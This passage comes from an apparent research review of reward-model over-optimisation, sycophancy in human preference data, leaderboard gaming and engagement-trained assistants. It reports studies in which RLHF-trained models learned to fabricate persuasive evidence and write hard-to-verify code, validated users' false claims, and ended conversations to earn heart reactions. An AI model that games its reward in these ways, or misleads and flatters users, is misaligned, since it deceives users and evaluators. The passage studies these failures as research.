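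Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data to correct the mistake. When people watched the reminders, the recommender updated its estimates and kept serving related videos after the boost ended. Games, anime and sports took up a larger share of the feed, and books and current affairs a smaller one. The categories that gained the most tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched before the experiment.

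After seeing the reminders, users became more likely to watch what the platform recommended in nearly all categories, not mainly those related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence against the main alternative explanation, that the reminders worked mainly by advertising celebrity content. They can't rule out that the reminders made people feel more attached to the platform as a whole.

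The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain. Only about 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in use, receiving one nearly doubled late-night use among the people the boost reached, which is a surprisingly large effect for one short video in a feed of about 400 a day. Games also gained several times as much in relative terms as celebrity entertainment. People who stay up later might watch more games anyway, so the extra use could have caused part of the change in the feed, rather than the other way round. The researchers expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

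Luo and colleagues think the recommender discovered preferences that users already had. If so, the result is not a real-world case of the shifts that Carroll and colleagues simulated. It is also unclear whether the users were worse off, because the study did not measure their sleep or ask how they felt about the extra viewing. They may have found videos they enjoyed more or stayed up later than they wanted to, and either would have counted as success under the recommender's objective.

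## What happens when an assistant is optimised harder against a learned reward?

A reward model's scores can keep climbing after people have started to like the results less. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI saw this in an early project to train language models on human preferences, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to them and trained policies to score well on it. The method worked. Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, was preferred to them 43 per cent of the time.

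The researchers then deliberately over-optimised against an earlier version of the reward model. They trained policies with a range of KL penalties and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, raters judged the summaries less favourably than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones raters thought were worse. When the researchers instead optimised for ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

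### Letting a model stand in for the raters

Plotting this rise and fall precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements, because every policy along the curve needs its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model.
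2. They generated pairs of replies and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, without using the gold scores.
5. They scored the resulting replies with the gold model.

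The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d = √KL, and found that the gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the base policy. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how fast the gains erode. Both are fitted parameters. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the optimisation pressure in the RLHF objective.

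For best-of-N, the number of candidates, N, determines the distance, because KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5d, which reaches zero at d = 2.

| Candidates (N) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The first six candidate replies provide three-quarters of the possible gain. A developer who generated 22,000 replies, thousands of times as many, would end up with the same quality as with six.

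Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000.

Under reinforcement learning, the decline is gentler per unit of distance, because log d grows more slowly than d. But reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe with one method is a poor guide to what is safe with the other. Adding a KL penalty did not help the policy reach a higher gold score at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

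Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional error with normal noise could not produce it.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. On the best-of-N curve, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so a smaller β raises the peak and moves it to a larger d. If a larger reward model halved β in the example and left α unchanged, the best number of candidates would rise from about 150 to about 24 million, and the highest gain would double.

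More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation.

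The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with each proxy. This peak score rose linearly with √(log M). According to this relationship, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak about three-quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new labels.

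Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit in a simplified model where the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the probability that any given reply is a suitable answer to the prompt. The gain is limited by the KL divergence or the information in the data, whichever is smaller. If the dataset compares 1,000 replies that suit a prompt, the data becomes the limit at a KL divergence of about 7. Optimising further brings no gain and may do harm. With more data, a developer can optimise harder, but this limit grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

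The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the near-perfect fit suggests. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well as one in √(log M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments also involved no policy training or human preferences.

### What an artificial judge can't show

The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, which is an imperfect guide to what people want. If the gold and proxy models share a mistake, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the problem of people choosing things that only seem to be what they asked for. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. An experiment with an artificial judge would have counted that as success. With real users, the turning point could therefore come earlier than these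 curves suggest. The Reddit summaries are important evidence because real people judged them, even though that experiment produced no general formula.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still over-optimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven levels of regularisation. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from where they started. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the results well. When regularisation was weak, most models peaked after seeing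 a quarter of the data and then got worse with further training.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected replies instead of widening it indefinitely. A developer could not have found the best stopping point from the usual training statistics. Within each model size, a model's accuracy at ranking the comparisons had no visible relation to the quality of its summaries.

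A similar gap appears when a language model acts as the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two short stories. Some judges answered immediately and others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold standard was a larger model trained to predict Reddit votes. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often at every size tested. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing policies, the gold model rated the quick judges' policies higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. In five of them, the lead was larger than chance variation in the ratings would explain. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

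Reasoning may not be the cause, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold model also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared the quick judges' preferences. When the researchers had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the quick judges' policies 42 times, close to half.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The general pattern recurs, but a training run may end long before the gold rating peaks. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the regularisation fifty-fold with a quick judge, the policy's best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 and had not started to fall. With a reasoning judge, however, their largest policy peaked at around step 130 and a policy half its size at around step 320. This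 needn't contradict the 2022 finding that policy size hardly matters, because that experiment located the peak by KL divergence, not training steps.

### Length, format and the look of expertise

Length is the best-documented feature that optimisation exploits. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to make small edits that improved a summary. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred the edited version 82.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1 per cent). This overall figure hides a bias towards longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people. Length explained about a third of the advantage of training their larger model on feedback rather than by imitation, though raters still preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the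 posters' own after the researchers adjusted for length.

Correcting for length alone does not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of DPO with a length penalty, and its win rate still rose and then fell, perhaps more sharply than without the penalty. They found that smaller models relied more on length, and suggest that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones.

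Optimisation can also make replies resemble one another. In one of the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, 94 per cent of the stories from a policy at its highest-rated point began with the same line. The judge compared only two stories at a time, but a repeated opening is a fault that shows only across many. A user might be happy with a single story and notice the repetition only after asking for ten.

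In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning on a proxy reward came to sound more like a lawyer while getting more answers wrong. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It failed 141 questions that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476-step run, accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50 to 33 per cent while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so keeping the model close to its starting point would not have been enough to prevent this drop.

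### Wrong answers that people accept

Inspecting the replies will catch a repeated opening line, but it may miss an assistant that has become better at defending wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested for this by giving people limited time to check a model's work from before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers. They trained the reading model on two different rewards, one learned from careful evaluations of such arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a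 public site where people compare assistants. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how evaluators checked programs.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful evaluations | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
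| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's more readable attempt passed 58.3 per cent.

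These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training setup cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. A model can't learn to be right from such examples, so any reward it gains on them has to come from being persuasive. About 35 per cent of the programming prompts were also cut short.

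Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task with the Arena-based reward. With a newer base model and a more realistic setup, the reward hacking disappeared, although the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the bugs, RLHF appeared to make the model much more accurate. They did not repeat the other two experiments, and they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The table is therefore poor evidence about normal RLHF. It may be better evidence about questions that a model has no way of answering correctly, but the newer base model did not start misleading people even when it learned little of use.

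### Leaderboards as targets

Chatbot Arena began as a way to measure assistants. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the more helpful one. The votes determine each model's rating on a public leaderboard. Hiding the names prevents brand loyalty from affecting the vote, but models can still overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site. As Wen and colleagues point out, the voters are often untrained people who spend about a minute on a comparison, less time than evaluators had in either of the tasks Wen and colleagues studied.

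A high rating is good publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena rating for Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models. The rating was for an experimental chat version that Meta had not released, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

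Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the site's rules encouraged this kind of selection. A small group of companies could test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's rating. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal opponent.

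Choosing among private variants is best-of-N applied to whole models. Even if ten variants are equally good, one will get a higher rating than the rest by chance, so if a company publishes only that rating, it partly reflects luck. The researchers tested this on the real site and found that submitting several variants could produce a higher best rating even when the models were identical.

The operators rejected the accusation of unfairness, saying that private testing was open to all developers and that they published ratings only for publicly available models. Collecting fresh votes after release would remove most of the luck, but not an advantage that came from suiting voters' tastes, since the new voters would probably have similar tastes. Developers can also train on Arena votes, as Wen and colleagues did. An assistant optimised on those votes could keep climbing the leaderboard after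 its answers had stopped improving, and readers could not detect this from the rankings alone.

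## Do human ratings reward flattery?

Voters on Chatbot Arena and raters hired by developers may prefer a reply because it is right, because it reads well or because it takes their side. If they reliably favour replies that take their side, assistants learn *sycophancy* from the ratings: agreeing with, praising or deferring to the user when correction or doubt is warranted. Researchers disagree about how much the ratings reward sycophancy.

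*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that human ratings are a partial cause of sycophancy. The work, which Anthropic first published in October 2023, began by testing five assistants on four kinds of free-form writing task. All five were consistently sycophantic. They shifted towards the user's views, gave way when the user questioned a fact, or repeated the user's mistakes.

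Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in existing human comparisons. They labelled replies with features, such as whether a reply was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds that a rater would choose a reply when the other features stayed the same. Raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness. People and reward models tended to prefer truthful replies, but not reliably. Optimising replies against the reward models sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic, and the researchers concluded that human preferences were probably part of the reason.

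This cautious conclusion does not establish how large the effect is or how often the agreement was a mistake. Accounting for truthfulness separates good agreement from bad when the user has made a factual claim, but it helps much less when the user has expressed an opinion or described a quarrel.

In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng, Yu and colleagues studied a broader fault they call social sycophancy, which is excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues recount in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that, in four datasets, the replies raters preferred showed more social sycophancy than the replies they rejected. The differences were statistically significant but small.

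### Counting only unwarranted agreement

In an audit published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. In one of their examples, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months plans to wreck the landlord's ratings from several accounts. Sympathy is appropriate, but a reply that treats the plan as merely sharing what happened endorses fake reviews.

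The researchers all did the work at Meta, which develops its own assistants. Of the three datasets they compared, raters favoured agreement least in Community Alignment, which three of the researchers helped create.

A language model graded the replies. It identified the user's claims, judged each as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify, and placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also flagged replies that agreed or pushed back when they shouldn't have. The first row of figures in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one. The gaps are in percentage points.

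| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as the user | Visitors to a public site | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in agreeableness | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
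| Gap in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Most of the apparent preference for agreement disappears in the second-to-last row. Arena voters disliked unwarranted pushback about twice as strongly as they leaned towards unwarranted agreement. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when one is right.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim, however. These are the gaps in agreeableness for four of them:

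| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about moral or personal matters | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about moral or personal matters | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for validation as weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That description fits Community Alignment well and HH-RLHF fairly well, but not Arena on moral and personal matters, where the gap was largest for invalid claims. As the researchers acknowledge, raters may favor validation for good reasons in a dataset full of valid claims, but a model trained on their ratings may still learn that agreeing with the user is rewarded.

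The grader may also be unreliable. On 299 test replies, it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92 per cent of the time, and it was stricter than they were in all 24 disagreements. But when two other language models graded the same preference data, the three models often disagreed. The main grader flagged 42 per cent of replies for inappropriate agreement, while the most lenient flagged 31 per cent. All three still rated the preferred replies as more agreeable on average in every dataset. If the grader's errors are unrelated to which reply the rater chose, they shrink the measured gaps, so the true gap in inappropriate agreement could be somewhat larger than 2 points.

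### How far a small bias can go

Whether 2 points matter depends on what training does with them. Shapira and colleagues define rater bias in a way that connects the two. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and pair each reply that agrees with it, y₁, with each reply that corrects it, y₀. The bias is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

B = average of log( P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / P(y₀ ≻ y₁) )

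B is 0 when raters choose the agreeing and correcting replies about equally often, and 0.41 when they choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in every pairing. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and there is enough data, B equals the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones.

B cannot be calculated from the win rate alone. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat any correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09 because the rare large losses outweigh the many small wins. The average reward would therefore favour correction, although agreement would still increase at any β above about 0.1.

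The Meta counts give a rough estimate of the bias in real data. In 10.9 per cent of Arena comparisons, only the preferred reply was flagged for inappropriate agreement, and in 8.8 per cent only the rejected reply was. When just one reply was flagged, it therefore won 55 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.21. If every flagged reply gets this bonus and is otherwise no better or worse than the rest, each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of inappropriate agreement by 1.24. The last two columns show the result for a model that starts at 10 per cent.

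| Dataset | Flagged reply's win rate | Implied bonus | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 0.32 | 13% | 35% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 0.21 | 12% | 24% |
| Community Alignment | 50.4% | 0.02 | 10% | 11% |

A small bias can thus more than triple the rate of inappropriate agreement, but only with a lot of optimisation. If the other qualities of a reply, such as clarity and relevance, vary with a standard deviation of 1 in reward, β = 5 moves the policy by a KL divergence of about 12.5, roughly as far as choosing the best of 700,000 replies would. Choosing the best of 16 would raise the rate in the Arena example only from 10 to about 14 per cent, because clarity and relevance would usually determine which reply had the highest reward.

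But if the 16 replies otherwise scored the same, the system would return an inappropriate one 81 per cent of the time, however small the bonus. A slight bias therefore does most harm when the reward model would otherwise give the replies similar scores, for example because it doesn't reliably score a correct answer above an equally fluent wrong one.

Strong biases can also cancel out in an average. Suppose agreement scores 1 point more than correction on a third of prompts and half a point less on the rest, so the average difference is zero. If β is 4 and agreement starts at 30 per cent on every prompt, the overall agreement rate rises only to 36 per cent. But on the third of prompts where agreement scores higher, it reaches 96 per cent.

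Shapira and colleagues tested three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons. The models favoured agreement with the user on a minority of prompts, and the largest was no less prone to this than the others. They favoured agreement slightly more when the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

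These gaps are indirect evidence about people, since Shapira and colleagues measured reward models and didn't estimate B from raters' choices. They produced the two kinds of reply by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the supportive replies may have been more encouraging or assertive as well as more agreeable. The researchers did not adjust for length or tone. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, including one of the three chosen at random as illustrations, which asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

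Nobody has yet connected the evidence from ratings with the evidence from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the ratings but trained no model on them. They note that when Sharma and colleagues optimised Claude 2 harder against a reward model, some but not all sycophantic features increased.

### Instructions that reward agreement

When a language model grades responses, the developer's written criteria replace a human rater's taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could accidentally reward sycophancy. An earlier study had produced about 3,600 labels for values found in real conversations with an assistant. They picked 20 that seemed likely to cause trouble, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, then asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each, without mentioning sycophancy.

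The criteria for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and those for supportiveness penalised replies that challenged the user's position.

For each of 20 values, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that emphasised the value and one with a judge that favoured its opposite. At each step the model wrote several replies to a prompt, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 per cent for the models trained to show the opposites. For every value, the model trained to show it had the higher rate. The gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, so it was still growing when training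 stopped.

The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. A judge with no special values already produced a high rate of the fault, 37.9 per cent, and emphasising a value added only 2 points. When 20 values chosen at random were emphasised, the rate rose for some and fell for others. A larger model, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the base policy, might also have weakened the effect.

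Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested a related change by training models to be warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), they report that such models could become less accurate and more sycophantic. This could happen even if raters don't prefer false answers. If warmth and agreement tend to go together in a model's replies, a developer who trains for warmth because people like it could also increase agreement. Making a model colder won't necessarily help, though. In the Meta experiment, the judge that played down empathy was the only one of the 20 opposites that failed to bring inappropriate agreement below the neutral rate.

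### Agreement that comes from the context

An assistant can also become more agreeable without further training. Many products insert a stored description of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of this added context on 14 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages written in the voices of invented users. Each message encouraged the assistant to accept a doubtful claim. In one, a student has built a college application essay around a statistic about student housing that the evidence doesn't support, and the deadline is three days away.

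| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long exchange about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversations, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The long exchange about science and mathematics alone | −1.45 |

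A profile of some other user made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message, not just to extra text. A profile that matched the message made all 14 models worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent across the models.

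The invented users state their tastes and beliefs more clearly than real people do, which probably exaggerates the effect of a profile. The test messages also include no valid claims, so an assistant that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. A very low rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether a model would agree with a valid claim.

This result limits what anyone can infer about raters from an assistant's behaviour. Each model had the same weights with and without the profile, so a difference in training ratings cannot explain why it became more agreeable.

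### Who rates, and what they rate

The three preference datasets collected people's judgments under different conditions. Arena visitors judge replies to their own questions. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to study how people's values vary, and its annotators chose among four replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these differences affect how people judge, and that Arena voters pick what they personally like.

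Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a rater who wrote the prompt is likely to share the misconception in it, and so to prefer the reply that repeats it. If so, feedback from the person who asked should reward more sycophancy than feedback from someone else. The 23-point gap for Arena's invalid moral claims fits this prediction, but other figures contradict it. When users made an invalid claim and were open to criticism, Arena voters preferred the less agreeable reply, by 3.5 points, while the preferred replies in HH-RLHF were more agreeable, by 6.7 points.

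The other comparisons are just as uneven. As the stakes of a wrong answer rose from low to high, the gap in agreeableness grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Community Alignment looks almost neutral overall, but its American annotators favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points when a factual claim was invalid, and the less agreeable reply by 14.2 points when people made contested claims about themselves. Some of these figures are based on only a few hundred comparisons.

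Some raters reward flattery on some subjects and under some instructions, but the average effect is small. Which of these factors matters most is unknown, because the datasets differ in raters, prompts, replies and instructions all at once. For a developer, the mix of prompts may matter as much as the choice of raters. Ratings collected mostly on factual questions with valid premises could look harmless in an audit, but the same raters could reward a good deal of unwarranted agreement when users ask the assistant about their quarrels.

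## What happens when users' own reactions become the reward?

Besides paying raters to compare replies, a developer can train an assistant on users' own reactions, such as tapping a thumb, asking for a different answer, continuing the conversation or coming back the next day. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and training on them is much the same as ranking a feed by likes and return visits.

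### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant, Meta AI, on heart emoji reactions from users. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. When the share of a user's first-day replies that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-ups. This is weak support for using hearts as a proxy. Contented users may both give hearts and come back, even if the hearts themselves have no effect. Hearts are also so rare, usually 0.1 per cent of replies, that training could not produce anything close to a 10-point rise.

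The researchers built the reward model by training a small language model on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, to predict which replies had received a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on three rewards: helpfulness and safety, both learned from annotators' comparisons, and predicted hearts. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

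Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies, about | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

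Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate version and 28 per cent with the aggressive one. The first figure is uncertain because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 per cent, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although many came from the same people. The 28 per cent rise is much more certain.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages are an odd way to describe Bradley-Terry scores, because only the differences between scores are meaningful. The differences here, 0.07 and 0.25, imply that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 52 and 56 per cent of the time. The aggressive version was therefore modestly less helpful, at least according to the reward model. Annotators did not score the replies in the live test.

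In OpenAI's early summarisation experiments, the reward model stopped predicting what people would prefer. Meta's reward model continued to predict hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18 and 33 per cent for the two versions, which is within the margin of error of the change in the heart rate among live users. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the heart rate. The problem was that hearts were an unreliable sign of a good answer. The researchers found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals. If users themselves give hearts that way, predicting hearts better would not have fixed either fault.

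### Why the model learned to say goodbye

The most aggressively trained version began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again when the user typed more. In another example, a user greeted the assistant and received a goodbye with a high predicted-heart score, saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

The cause was in the training data. People tended to give a heart at the end of a conversation that had gone well, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The reward model correctly learned that farewells go with hearts. During training, any of the four draft replies that sounded like a farewell had an advantage over the others, even when the user did not want to leave. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because a good conversation leads to both the goodbye and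 the heart, but adding a goodbye does not make the conversation good.

Goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts, though. The aggressive version produced about 21,000 more goodbyes per million replies than the baseline did. Even if each kept its doubled chance of a heart, they would account for only about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Removing the goodbyes would have fixed the most visible fault but left most of the personality change in place.

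Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A system trained on engagement would be expected to ask more, since a question at the end of a reply invites another message. Training for approval and training for engagement thus seem to favor different behavior, though a feed platform might treat the two as measures of the same thing. Han and colleagues give no results from the live test for conversation length or return visits, so it is unknown whether people used the assistant less.

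### Training for longer conversations and return visits

Some developers train directly on engagement. One is the company behind Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In the company's 2023 paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues argue that the inherent goal of such a chatbot is to be engaging and entertaining, which would make the proxy, engagement, nearly the same as the goal.

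The company did not need raters because its records showed, for each reply, whether the user sent another message and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The researchers trained small reward models to predict these events, then used best-of-4 to choose each reply that the user saw. They gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the group with no reward model.

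| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

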